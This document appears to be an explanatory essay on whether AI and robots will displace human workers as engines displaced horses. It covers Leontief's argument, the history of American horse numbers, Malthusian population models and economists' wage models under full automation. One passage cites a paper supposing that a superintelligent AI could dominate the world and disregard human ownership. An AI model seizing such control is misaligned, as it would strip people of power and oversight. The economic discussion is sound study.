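# Humans as owners and final consumers, horses as production inputs: can capital income and redistribution replace wages?

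## What is the comparison with horses, and how do people differ from them?

The comparison with horses is the argument that AI and robots may displace human workers as engines displaced horses. In 1900 horses ploughed fields, hauled freight and carried passengers across the industrial world. Over the next sixty years tractors, lorries and cars took over nearly all of that work. People had kept most horses almost solely for work, so the American horse population fell by more than four fifths. Critics reply that people, unlike horses, own things, vote, and are the customers for whom an economy is supposed to produce.

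The best-known version of the comparison comes from a chapter by Wassily Leontief (1906–1999), an American economist and Nobel laureate, in the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983). In the chapter, which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints, Leontief wrote that the first industrial revolution took over people's muscle work but made their minds more valuable, because somebody had to guide the machines. Competition for that mental labour pushed real wages up for 200 years. He thought computers were different because they replace the mental work too. A machine can in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions. The role of humans as the most important factor of production was therefore "bound to diminish", as the role of horses in farming had diminished before tractors eliminated it.

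Leontief rejected two standard reassurances from economists. The first was that workers who lose jobs in one industry will find them in another, perhaps after retraining. He wrote that this was no more valid than claiming that horses who lost their jobs in transport and farming must have had some other productive use. The second was that lower wages would keep people employed. He granted that they might for a while, just as smaller oat rations could delay a horse's replacement by a tractor. But tractors keep improving, and nobody can cut the oats below a certain point. In a competitive market left to itself, surplus workers would therefore fare much as surplus horses had.

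The gloomy forecast that went with this comparison has not come true so far. American unemployment passed 10 percent in 1982. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a 2025 essay, points out that it has generally stayed far below that level since, and that median real wages have not fallen. Most economists scoff at the comparison, partly for that reason. The essay still defends it, because horses also looked secure through the age of canals and railways, until an engine arrived that could replace them in almost everything.

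### A farm with an owner, a hired hand and a horse

A small farm can illustrate the main economic terms in this dispute. Suppose a woman owns some land, a barn, a plough and a horse, but does none of the farm work herself. She employs one farmhand. In a year the farm sells wheat for $105,000 (the figures are invented). Oats, shoeing and the vet cost $5,000, which leaves $100,000 of income. The farmhand gets $60,000 in wages and the owner keeps $40,000.

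The farmhand's labour and the horse's labour are both production inputs, things a producer uses to make something else. The owner pays for ploughing because a miller will buy the wheat, and the miller buys wheat because people eat bread. Economists call this derived demand, meaning demand for something because of what it helps to produce. The person who eats the bread is a final consumer, someone who buys goods for their own use and not as an input to further production. The farmhand is also a final consumer when he spends his wages. The horse eats too, but the owner buys its oats to get the ploughing done.

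Like the barn and the plough, the horse is also a capital good, a durable thing that somebody owns, uses to produce other things, and keeps only while it pays for itself. The farmhand is not a capital good, because nobody owns him and the farmer buys only his time.

Her $40,000 is capital income, which is income from owning assets. In a larger economy it takes the form of dividends, interest, rent and profit. The labour share is the fraction of all income that goes to workers as wages, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to owners. On this farm they are 60 and 40 percent. The horse has no share, because its oats are an expense. Real economies divide income in roughly the same way. According to *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a transcribed conversation with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, about 60 percent of the economy has gone to wages for many hundreds of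 years, and most of the rest has gone to people who own machines, land and claims on companies.

The labour share can fall without wages falling. If better machinery raised the farm's income to $1 million and the farmhand still got $60,000, the labour share would be 6 percent, but he would eat as well as before. The distinction matters because, as Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* notes, the labour share falls towards zero in every canonical model of automation and growth if automation goes far enough. The reasoning is that if machines can do everything people can do, and outnumber them, the machines' owners will collect more income than the workers, though that alone does not determine how much any worker earns.

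Capital has so far needed workers, which has limited how much owners can gain by accumulating more of it. Trammell and Patel point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that a third hammer adds less than the first two as long as people have only two hands. Similarly, a second plough horse adds little when there is only one man to drive it. This particular limit does not apply to a machine that needs no driver.

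Suppose a tractor becomes available that does the horse's ploughing for a total of $3,000 a year. The horse's work is now worth at most $3,000 to the owner, but its keep still costs $5,000, so she sells it. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* treats this cost of upkeep as the horse's "subsistence wage". Some years later, a robot becomes available that does everything the farmhand did for $10,000 a year. He can offer to work for $10,000, but he needs $20,000 a year to stay fed, housed and healthy.

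The farm still sells $105,000 of wheat. After $13,000 for the two machines, the remaining $92,000 all goes to the owner, so the labour share is zero. Her income has more than doubled through the same events that put the horse and the farmhand out of work. Leontief's comparison of the farmhand with the horse leaves her out.

### The reply of 2015

In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2015), Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, both then at MIT, took Leontief more seriously than most economists did. They agreed with him that endless human wants do not guarantee jobs. Demand for transport grew enormously in the twentieth century, but this did very little to keep horses in work. They allowed a "real possibility" that human labour as a whole would decline in the same way, but argued that people differ from horses in ways Leontief had missed.

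People want some things only from other people. Brynjolfsson and McAfee mentioned plays and sporting events, the bar whose regulars come for the hospitality, and the coaches, teachers and therapists whose bond with a client is much of what the client pays for. They called this the strongest reason to expect that human labour would not disappear soon. Economists still make this argument. Fortune (2026) reports that Imas begins his version with the example of Starbucks, which sells a highly standardised product and could have used existing technology to remove human labour from its shops years ago.

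The philosopher Nick Bostrom had considered the same possibility, with less confidence, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In a passage excerpted in Afflictor's *Could A Similar Fate Befall The Human Species?*, he wrote that future consumers might prefer human athletes, artists and leaders to machines that were just as good or better, but that it was unclear how widespread such tastes would be. He observed that most of the horses still alive are kept because people have a similar taste for riding and racing them. He added that nobody has yet seriously tested this taste, and that demand for real horses would probably fall further if someone sold a cheap mechanical animal that ran on hay and looked, felt and smelled like a horse.

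(Brynjolfsson and McAfee also counted on skills that machines did not yet have, such as clearing a restaurant table as well as a busboy can. They expected this to protect workers for at least a decade. The decade is over, and in any case a gap in what machines can do is not a lasting difference between a person and a horse.)

Brynjolfsson and McAfee's next difference is that people, unlike horses, can own capital. They point out that in capitalist countries, people own all the wealth that governments do not, either directly or through, for example, retirement funds. Someone with capital to invest or spend remains economically important even with no labour to sell, and people as a group could choose to redistribute capital to make up for the wages they lose to robots.

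Bostrom had made this point a year earlier, in the chapter of *Superintelligence* where he discusses horses. He wrote that "If humans remain the owners of this capital", their total income would grow astronomically, even though they would no longer earn wages (quoted in a chapter summary, Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence*, 2020). His claim depends on people remaining the owners, and it concerns only their total income. Bostrom knew that many people own nothing, or owe more than they own. He thought that even they could become extremely rich, because a small fraction of that total, given by wealthy donors or raised through taxes, would be a fortune by present standards.

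Brynjolfsson and McAfee had a serious reservation about the ownership point, which is that wealth is very unevenly distributed. They quoted the economist Thomas Piketty, who found that in every known society the poorer half of the population has owned "virtually nothing", generally little more than 5 percent of total wealth. They also cited an estimate by the bank Credit Suisse that the richest 1 percent held 48 percent of the world's wealth in 2014, and they expected automation to concentrate it further. They suggested spreading the ownership or the proceeds through a "robot dividend", possibly modeled on Alaska's oil fund.

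People might get such a dividend by voting for it. Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote that voters already settle many economic matters, from the minimum wage to the legality of Uber and Airbnb, and could choose to restrict job-destroying technologies. People could also revolt if a large enough group came to feel that their government was indifferent or hostile to them, they wrote, pointing to the Occupy Wall Street movement and the anti-austerity protests in Greece. Horses, as far as anyone can tell, did not resist being replaced. Brynjolfsson and McAfee's essay does not examine whether votes and revolts would still work for people whose labour nobody needs.

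Leontief recognised some of this himself. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he wrote that "human beings are not horses", since they can reason and, in a democracy, vote. In the 1983 chapter he joked that horses would have fared very differently if they had been able to join the Republican or Democratic Party, because Congress could have put 20 million unemployed horses out to pasture and charged it to the defence budget. He proposed sharing out the remaining work through shorter hours, longer holidays and earlier retirement, and topping up wages with transfers from outside the market, modelled on social security and unemployment insurance. He did not want employers to make up the lost income with higher hourly pay, because that would only make them buy machines faster.

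Neither piece proposes that workers should live on capital income. Leontief came closest in a remark about leisure in the 1983 chapter. Some doubted that ordinary people could cope with so much free time, and he answered that idleness had not seemed to demoralise the upper classes of Victorian England. Those classes lived largely on rent and interest, though he didn't mention this.

### Work, income and survival

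The claim that people will go the way of the horse combines at least three predictions: that people will have no paid work, that they will have no income, and that there will be far fewer of them, with those who remain having no power over what happens to them. For a horse, these hardly needed separating. It had no savings and no claim on anyone, so once its work stopped covering its keep, its life depended on its owner's affection. But people can have an income without a job, as pensioners do, or without a vote, as children who inherit fortunes do.

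Leontief's comparison most directly addresses whether people will have paid work, and economists still disagree about this. Albrecht explains in *You are not a horse* that demand for human labor would collapse completely only if no dollar spent anywhere in the economy paid for human work at any point in the supply chain. Hendrickson (2026) argues in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?* that people would still have work even if machines were better than them at everything, because who does what depends on each party's relative strengths. Bostrom, by contrast, thought wages could fall below what a person needs to live.

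Ownership does not bear on this dispute. If the hired hand had put his savings into shares of the robot company, the farmer would have no more reason to employ him than before. In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) does connect ownership to jobs. He argues that people will decide how to spend the gains from AI because they own the AIs, and he expects them to spend a good deal on things that other people make. But in that argument the jobs depend on what the owners like to buy, since owners who preferred machine-made goods would be just as rich and would employ nobody.

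Whether people would still have an income if wages disappeared depends heavily on ownership, because capital income is what would be left. But the total doesn't determine how it is distributed, and Bostrom's astronomical total is compatible with a farmer who has everything and a farmhand who has nothing. The farmhand would have an income only if he owned something himself, or if the farmer, or a government that taxed her, gave him a share. That is why Brynjolfsson and McAfee put voting and revolt alongside ownership.

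Ownership also affects whether people survive in number and keep power, because an income buys food and the owner of a machine normally decides what it does. RethinkX's *What do you mean by "this time we are the horses"?* accepts the comparison for labour, but argues that people will not be disposed of as horses were, because people design, build and own the machines. A paper on the website of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, extends the comparison to survival. It treats the collapse in horse numbers as a proof of concept for the danger that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person, could pose to human existence. If such an AI dominated the world, the farmer's ownership of her robot would protect her only if the AI, or someone able to restrain it, respected that ownership.

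## What decided how many horses there were, and what decides how many people there are?

The number of working horses depended on their owners, who bred, bought, fed and sold them according to what their work was worth. Owners had to decide before a foal was born whether rearing it would pay, and then decide each year whether to keep feeding the working horse. The cost of rearing a horse was harder to justify than the cost of feeding one that already worked, which explains much of how horses disappeared from American farms.

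### Breeding a horse and keeping one

Suppose that rearing a horse to working age costs 300, that it then works for ten years, that its upkeep costs 100 a year, and that the interest rate is 5 percent (the numbers are invented). If its work is worth 150 a year, it brings in 50 a year more than it costs. A breeder can't simply multiply 50 by ten, because money in hand could earn interest in the meantime and is therefore worth more than money that arrives years from now. She has to discount each year's 50 at 5 percent and add up the results:

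50/1.05 + 50/1.05² + … + 50/1.05¹⁰ ≈ 386

That is more than 300, so breeding the horse pays.

Now suppose that cheap tractors push the value of the work down to 130 a year. The surplus is 30 a year, which is worth about 232 today, so rearing a foal for 300 loses money and breeding stops. But someone who already has a grown horse has spent the 300 and cannot get it back. The horse brings in 130 a year and costs 100, so she keeps it. She will sell it or have it slaughtered only if the value of its work falls below 100 a year (or a threshold very slightly above 100, if a slaughterhouse would pay her for it).

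With these numbers, breeding is profitable only if a year's work is worth more than about 139. If it is worth between 100 and 139, the living horses work until they are too old and no foals replace them, so the population dies out without anybody getting rid of a horse.

Hendrickson argues that relative strengths decide who does what, which economists call comparative advantage. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* uses an example to explain why this was not enough to keep horses in work. A horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of freight, while a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. A farmer with three acres to plough still gains by giving one of them to the horse, because the tractor can then haul another 10 ton-miles. But if those 10 ton-miles earn less than the horse's daily feed costs, the farmer is better off without the horse.

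The economic historian Clark (2006) made the same point about wages in *A Farewell to Alms*. England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901, more than ever before, although railways had long ago taken over long-distance haulage. By 1924 it had fewer than 2 million. Clark wrote that all these horses could always have stayed in work at some wage, but that this wage "did not pay their feed", and certainly not the breeding of replacements.

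### How American farms lost their horses

Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, studied the American case as a problem of replacing old equipment. They compared the market price of a grown horse with the cost of rearing one, which they took from a 1912 government survey. They were tempted to call the ratio of price to cost "Dobbin's q", after Tobin's q, the ratio of an asset's market price to the cost of reproducing it. Rearing a horse is profitable when the ratio is above one, but buying a grown horse is cheaper when it is below one. In the invented example, the ratio falls from about 1.3 to about 0.8 when the tractors arrive.

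Breeders followed the ratio closely. Olmstead and Rhode found that a lasting 10 percent fall in it reduced the number of foals, relative to all horses, by roughly 7 to 9 percent. (The real response was gradual, unlike the sharp cut-off in the example, presumably because costs and uses differed from farm to farm.) In six important breeding states, the number of licensed studs typically fell by more than two thirds between about 1915 and the mid-1920s. By 1931 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) was warning that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million foals needed each year to maintain the population. The average horse or mule was about 9 years old in 1923 and more than 12 in 1935.

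The horses already at work lasted much longer, partly because they became cheap. Adjusted for inflation, a grown horse in 1925 cost less than half of what it had in 1915. Prices fell even where tractors were rare. In the East South Central states, only 1.3 percent of farms had a tractor in 1925, but horse prices there had halved in five years because northern farms and cities were getting rid of their animals.

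Feed became cheaper too. A farm horse ate the produce of about three acres, so each horse that farmers did not replace left more feed for the others, and the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. But feed was only part of the upkeep. In the discussion below *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the essay's author suggests that shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's own time did not become cheaper in the same way. Olmstead and Rhode cite a USDA estimate that by 1944 tractors were saving farmers 760 million hours a year of animal care and 940 million hours of field work.

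Early tractors also couldn't do every job on a farm. Farmers needed horses to cultivate between rows of growing crops, for example, until general-purpose tractors appeared in 1924. In 1940, 18.6 percent of farms had both tractors and draft animals, and only 4.5 percent had tractors alone. Rubber tyres and other improvements let tractors take over the remaining tasks one by one, and by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed a horse.

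Even then, farmers sent fewer horses to slaughter than popular accounts suggest. Clark writes that owners hauled them off to the knacker's yard, and Bostrom, in a passage Afflictor reprints, describes meatpackers turning them into dog food and glue. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940, federally inspected plants slaughtered only 19,000, or 6 percent. The share rose after the war but stayed below half even at its peak, though other slaughterhouses may have killed some of the rest. Olmstead and Rhode attribute the low share partly to farmers' attachment to their old horses. The population collapsed mainly because farmers let these animals grow old and did not breed replacements.

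Published figures for the collapse vary, mostly because they cover different animals. The table compares several, including those in the American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024) and in *Commonweal* magazine.

| Source | Animals counted | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmstead and Rhode | Horses and mules on farms | 26.7 million (1918, the peak) | Under 3 million (1960) |
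| Olmstead and Rhode | Horses off farms | 3.45 million (1910) | 380,000 (1925) |
| American Horse Council Foundation | "Equine population" | 25 million (1920) | 3 million (1960) |
| Albrecht | Horses in 1920, farm horses and mules in 1960 | 27.3 million (1920) | About 3 million (1960) |
| Bostrom, in Afflictor | "Horses" | 26 million (1915) | 2 million (early 1950s) |
| Commonweal | "Horses" | 20 million (1915) | 4.5 million (1959) |

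Bostrom's 26 million for 1915 probably includes mules, and Commonweal's 20 million probably doesn't. Albrecht's figure for 1920 is close to the sum of the foundation's 25 million and the 2.1 million horses then not kept on farms. Bostrom's 2 million looks too low for the early 1950s, since *Learning (more) from horse employment history* puts the fall by 1950 at 70 percent, which would leave about 8 million. Commonweal's 4.5 million is harder to explain, though it may include riding horses not kept on farms. The best-documented series, for horses and mules on farms, fell by almost 90 percent.

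### Horses kept for pleasure

There are more horses in the United States today than in 1960. The American Horse Council's *Economic impact study* estimated that there were 6.65 million in 2023, down from 7.2 million in the council's previous study, according to EquiManagement's *Business Briefs*. USDA's *2022 Census of Agriculture* counted only 2.4 million horses and ponies, plus about 258,000 mules, burros and donkeys, because it is limited to farms and leaves out most riding and boarding stables.

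Some of these horses still work on ranches or pull Amish buggies, but people now use horses mostly for sport, recreation and therapy. In 2005, USEF, the governing body of American equestrian sport, published a breakdown of the estimated 9.2 million horses at the time. About 3.9 million were for recreation, 2.7 million for showing and 0.8 million for racing. Fewer than a fifth were for anything else.

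A riding horse is a consumption good. Its owner pays for it because she enjoys it, as she might pay for a boat, and it doesn't have to earn its keep. In the American Horse Council Foundation's study, owners who belonged to a horse association spent an average of about $19,000 a year on each recreational horse, and other owners about $3,100. (A racehorse is a mixed case, since it can win prize money. But the money exists because people like watching races.)

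The number of such horses depends on what their owners like and can afford. Breeders registered about 2,000 Thoroughbred foals a year in the 1920s and more than 50,000 a year by the late 1980s, while farm horses were disappearing. Then the recession that began in 2007 hurt the industry. Registrations across the main breeds fell from an average of 280,000 a year in the early 2000s to about 105,000 by 2019, and have since recovered slightly.

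### Births, wages and capital

Nobody makes the breeder's calculation for people. Parents decide whether to have a child, but they don't own the wages the child will later earn. Slavery was an exception, because slaveholders did own people as capital goods. Olmstead and Rhode liken the question of whether horses were still profitable to economic historians' debate about the profitability of slavery.

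In rich countries, people with higher incomes do not generally have more children. Clark cites figures showing no link between household income and the number of children at home for married women aged 30 to 42 in Canada, Finland, Germany, Sweden, Britain and the United States, in either 1980 or 2000. He also gives figures for England in 1999 in which the rich had fewer children than the poor, 1.33 against 1.64. The two sets of figures don't quite agree about Britain, but neither shows births rising with income. Births also did not rise as England grew richer. English women who lived through their childbearing years had nearly five children on average from the 1540s to the 1890s, and women in England had fewer than two by 2000.

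Economists disagree about why birth rates fell. Gary Becker argued that children take up a lot of time, which becomes more expensive as incomes rise. Clark doubts that income fully explains the fall, because around 1620 men who were rich even by the standards of 1891 left nearly four surviving children each. He suggests that parents may always have wanted two or three surviving children, and had to have five or more when so many died young. He also suggests that women wanted fewer children than men did and gradually gained more say. In all these accounts parents' wishes matter, and employers' demand for workers does not determine the number of people the way farmers' demand determined the number of horses.

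Before about 1800, however, human numbers did follow income. Clark's model of this period builds on the work of Thomas Malthus, who published his essay on population in 1798. It has three assumptions:

- Custom fixes each society's birth rate.
- The death rate falls as people live better.
- People live worse as their numbers grow, because land is limited and each extra worker adds less to output than the one before.

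Suppose someone invents a better plough. Incomes rise, fewer people die, and the population grows. As it grows, income per head falls until deaths again equal births. The population is then larger, but people are no richer than their ancestors. If incomes are too low, deaths exceed births, and the population shrinks until there is enough land per head for births to equal deaths.

Clark calls the income at which the population is stable the "subsistence income", but it can be far more than people need to stay alive and healthy. The English population was stable around both 1400 and 1650. A farm labourer's daily wage would have bought 18 pounds of wheat around 1400 and nine around 1650, though two pounds a day were enough to keep him fit for work.

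Clark goes further and claims that average incomes had no upward trend before 1800. Other historians think that England and the Netherlands grew substantially richer between 1200 and 1800. In *Malthus, Wages, and Preindustrial Growth* (2012), Clark, Cummins and Smith answered with evidence from probate records that only about 60 percent of English workers were in farming in the 1560s and 1570s, which suggests that the country was already fairly rich. The two sides disagree about how completely population growth offset the gains from new technology, but either view is compatible with it having offset a good part of them.

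Something similar could happen to people who live on capital income. Their income per head falls whenever their numbers grow faster than total capital income. If capital income grew by 2 percent a year and the population by 3 percent, income per head would halve in about 70 years. A population grows by 3 percent a year if it has 50 births and 20 deaths per thousand people. Clark lists Niger, Somalia and Uganda as having more than 50 births per thousand.

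Four heirs to a fortune each get half as much as two would. In pre-industrial England the richest men left almost four surviving children on average, twice as many as the poorest. Not all of these children could keep their fathers' position, and Clark describes how the sons of large landowners became smallholders and the sons of craftsmen became labourers.

He thinks industrial countries escaped the trap partly because their people stopped having more children as incomes rose. Otherwise, population growth might eventually have strained land and resources so much that incomes stopped rising. Machines are easier to multiply than land, so capital could perhaps keep up with a growing population for a long time, although machines need land and materials too. At present birth rates the problem does not arise. But rich countries have had small families for only about a century, during which most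 adults have worked for wages. If Becker was right that people have few children because their time is so valuable, the end of paid work would remove that reason.

### People who own nothing

In Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015), the economist Brad DeLong, like Leontief, pointed out that the usual argument that displaced workers will find other jobs applies equally to horses, yet the United States reached "peak horse" in the 1910s. He asked what "peak human" would look like and, in the hardest case, if human work also stopped being worth its upkeep, "what will happen to those who do not own property".

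DeLong was responding to a paper by Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth, who expected most workers to keep useful jobs. They accepted that some might need wage top-ups or state-provided food, housing and health care. They also thought that cheap goods would greatly reduce inequality in access to basic necessities. DeLong noted that this requires the prices of goods to fall faster than the value of the median worker's labour. Cheaper hay did not prevent the decline in the number of horses.

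Clark wrote that if computers eventually take over the last skills of unskilled workers, the people they displace will have to rely on "the charity of their fellow citizens".

This seems right about income, provided that charity includes help from relatives and taxpayers. A man with no property, whose labour sells for less than he needs to live on, is in much the same position as an old plough horse whose owner is fond of it. Unlike the horse, he could trade services with others in his position, but none of them would own the land or tools they needed to grow food.

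Nobody owns a person without property, so nobody may sell him or send him to slaughter, but this doesn't feed him. In one way he is worse off than the horses were. Their numbers fell mostly because owners bred fewer foals, which did no harm to any living horse. People without property already exist, and they would go on having children for reasons that have little to do with the market value of labour. If nobody supported them, their numbers would fall as they do in Malthus's model, through a rise in deaths.

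He can, however, help decide whether he is supported. He may be able to vote for the taxes that would fund his support, and a pension written into law does not depend on anyone's affection from year to year. The money would still have to come from other people's property, so he would receive it only as long as the owners were willing to pay or a government could make them.

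## Would people still earn wages if machines could do all the work?

Under full automation, AI and robots could do every economically valuable task without human help. How much people would need income from property depends on what would then happen to wages. If a full-time wage still covered food, housing and health care, ownership of the machines would mainly determine who was rich. If it didn't, people without property would need help from relatives or taxpayers to afford basics such as food.

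People could still earn wages even if machines could do all the work, because a machine may cost more than the person it could replace, or there may be too few machines for all the work people want done. Economists disagree about how high wages would be and what share of total income they would make up, and the two can move in opposite directions.

### How easily machines replace workers

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms swap labour for capital when their relative price changes. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, imagines wages rising by 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment. If firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. If they hardly change the mix because each machine needs its operator, the elasticity is close to zero. If a machine can replace a worker at the same fixed rate in every use, the elasticity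 is infinite.

A production function is a formula for how much output comes from given amounts of capital and labour. A common one is

Y = [0.4 × K^r + 0.6 × L^r]^(1/r)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and the elasticity is 1/(1 − r). Say that K, L and Y all start at 1, and that capital and labour each earn what their last unit adds to output. Capital then starts with 40 percent of income and labour with 60, and afterwards

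capital income ÷ wages = (0.4/0.6) × (K/L)^r

Adding capital lowers the capital share if the elasticity is below one, where r is negative, and raises it if the elasticity is above one. The table shows the results when capital grows a hundredfold and the number of workers stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Labour share | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times as high | 99% | 2.7 times as high |
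| 1 | 6.3 times | 60% | 6.3 times |
| 2 | 21 times | 13% | 4.6 times |
| Infinite | 41 times | 1.5% | Unchanged |

In this calculation, more capital never lowers wages. Even at an elasticity of 2, where the labour share drops to 13 percent, each worker earns 4.6 times as much as before. But the calculation only adds capital of the same kind. Wages can fall when somebody invents a new kind, like the robot that did all the farmhand's work for half of what he needed to live on.

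Trammell and Patel accept that the elasticity has been below one so far. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found this result to be very robust, at least for the United States. They add that inventors have mostly looked for ways to save labour, which would be odd if labour were not the bottleneck. When the elasticity is below one, owners of capital are like owners of oases in a desert. If they all dig more wells until the desert becomes a swamp, they have far more water to sell but earn less in total, because the price has fallen so much.

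### The wage of someone whom a machine could replace

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what happens to wages when computers, with robots where necessary, can do every kind of work and computing power ("compute") keeps growing. He separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Producing food and energy is probably bottleneck work, while hospitality and crafts may be supplementary.

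Restrepo's main result is that machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. Otherwise, the fixed amount of human work would limit how much the growing amount of machine work could produce. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human because it pays too little to justify using compute on it.

Once machines do bottleneck work, the wage for it tends toward the value of the compute that could do the same work. Suppose one unit of compute adds $2 to output per hour, and replicating an hour of a bookkeeper's work takes five units. Firms won't pay her more than $10 an hour, because they could rent five units instead. They also can't hire her for much less, because a rival could offer her more and use five units elsewhere. For the supplementary work that machines leave to people, the wage is below the cost of the compute that could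 do it.

The bookkeeper still earns $10 when the economy has a thousand times as much compute, because each unit still adds $2. Total income has grown enormously, so wages are a much smaller share of it, and that share tends to zero as compute grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers could perform about 10^21, the equivalent of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. But he also cites an estimate that the total could eventually reach 10^54, which would make the contribution of a few billion brains negligible.

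In this model, her wage stays the same if computing becomes equally more efficient at every task. If engineers halve the compute that every task requires, an hour of bookkeeping is worth only 2.5 units, but each unit now adds $4, so she still earns $10. Her wage falls if bookkeeping in particular becomes easier for machines. If only bookkeeping comes to need half as much compute, she earns about $5 an hour, or $10,000 for a year of 2,000 hours. If she needs $20,000 a year to live, she is in the farmhand's position, with a wage that is positive but too low to support her.

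### Why total wages might not fall, and why land matters

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group can't earn less than they did before AI if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If a representative 1 percent of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as they did before, they would produce what they used to earn, and the rest of the economy would lose what they earn now. Production in competitive markets is already efficient, so the move cannot raise total output. The workers must therefore earn at least as much now as they used to.

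The proof applies to total wages, not to each person's wage. Pay in some occupations can fall sharply, and how suddenly it falls depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually as it becomes more abundant, and total wages rise smoothly. If compute is plentiful and firms are only waiting for better algorithms, pay in an occupation drops suddenly when software can do the last task that still required its workers.

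A more serious problem is that land and energy are scarce too, as well as compute and skill. People in the zone without AI would have to outbid the AI economy for them. A man who farms ten rented acres without AI might sell his crops for $30,000 a year and pay $8,000 in rent. That leaves $22,000, slightly more than the $20,000 he needs. Then companies that want land for solar panels and data centres push the rent up to $15,000. If crop prices stay the same, he has $15,000 left and can't support himself, even though he works as well as before and no machine has taken over his work.

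Restrepo recognises this exception, but thinks the potential losses are limited, partly because AI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and the returns to land together would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is true of people as a whole, but land, unlike labour, is not something most people are born owning. The farmer would have been better off if he had owned his ten acres, since he could let them for $15,000 and look for other work, but as a tenant he has only his labour.

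Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, considers a worse case for workers, in which compute is worth nothing. The bookkeeper's wage comes from the compute she frees for other uses. If there are more computers than useful things for them to do, some sit idle, and freeing another is worthless. In Garicano's model, everyone who knows less than the AI then loses their job, and most of the income goes to the owners of whatever opportunities remain.

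He thinks people would become horses in this way only if three conditions held at once:

- AI works without needing a person anywhere in the process.
- There is more compute than there are opportunities to use it.
- Creating a new opportunity costs at least as much as the AI's work on it is worth.

He uses "creating an opportunity" to mean turning a messy need into a task that a machine can attempt and somebody can check. If the AI's work on such a task is worth 80 cents on average and preparing the task costs 30 cents, entrepreneurs keep preparing tasks until compute is scarce again and the compute for one task rents for the remaining 50 cents.

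Garicano uses radiology to show why it matters whether a job still needs a person. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, but in 2025 demand for radiologists and their pay were at record levels, because hospitals still needed a person in each case to handle unusual images and take responsibility. Full automation would by definition remove that need. Workers' wages would then depend on people continuing to find new uses for compute. That seems likely for a long time, since even very cheap machines could be used for medicine or for building more machines.

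### Could the labour share fall to zero?

Trammell and Patel argue that AI and robots will eventually raise the elasticity above one. Robots would then stay useful as they multiplied, and the capital share would rise towards one. Since capital is spread much less evenly than wages, Trammell and Patel expect extreme inequality unless governments tax capital heavily. Albrecht replied in January 2026 that such a tax would hurt workers as long as production still needed them.

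He finds it plausible that the capital share will rise, but his main objection is to the claim that it will approach 100 percent. For that to happen, he argues, either capital and labour must be perfect substitutes, or the return on capital must never fall below depreciation plus the return savers require, however much capital there is.

Albrecht treats labour as worthless if machines are perfect substitutes for it, because firms would replace every worker as soon as a robot was 1 percent cheaper. This seems too strong, since the worker could keep the job by accepting 1 percent less. With perfect substitutes, the wage depends on the cost of the machine, much as in Restrepo's model. The labour share approaches zero only if machines also become extremely numerous or extremely cheap.

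Savers put off spending only if their return covers what their machines lose in value and leaves them something extra, perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year in Albrecht's estimate. With the same production function and an elasticity of 2, if capital at first earns 20 percent a year before depreciation, the return falls as capital accumulates, but never below 8 percent.

If savers require a return of 4 percent after depreciation and machines lose 3 percent of their value each year, people keep investing as long as the return before depreciation is above 7 percent. It never falls that low, so capital grows without limit and the labour share tends to zero. If machines lose 10 percent a year instead, savers need 14 percent before depreciation. The return falls to that level once the capital stock has quadrupled, and accumulation stops. The labour share has then fallen from 60 to 43 percent, but wages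 have risen by 40 percent.

This is an example of Albrecht's middle case, in which the capital share might reach 50, 60 or even 70 percent and then stay there. He thinks Trammell and Patel skip this case. He expects high depreciation because the same progress that makes machines good at replacing workers also makes last year's machines obsolete. A chip loses value when a better one comes out, even if it still works.

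That argument is good for a period of rapid progress but weaker for the period afterwards, because a robot that nobody can improve much will lose value only as it wears out. As Albrecht acknowledges, robots that build other robots would also make new capital cheaper, so people would keep investing for longer. Restrepo avoids the issue by assuming that compute grows without bound, rather than deriving this growth from people's saving decisions.

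Albrecht also notes that a shortage of land could lower the return on capital. Machine owners might then not collect all the income, but workers would gain little if landowners collected the rest.

### Would owners spend their gains on human work?

Tabarrok expects the owners of AIs to spend much of their gains on human work. When tractors and lorries made food and transport cheap, consumers spent what they saved mostly on things horses could not provide. People are more versatile than horses, so they could move into whatever work the owners wanted to pay for. He concedes that this might not happen, for example if people spent most of their lives in virtual worlds and competed there for status goods that only AI could make.

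In *You are not a horse*, Albrecht supposes that AI takes over 85 percent of the economy, including nearly all of software, law, medicine and logistics. The remaining 15 percent of spending goes to things like elder care, live performance and skilled trades, and at least 30 percent of that money pays for human labour. The labour share is then at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 percent.

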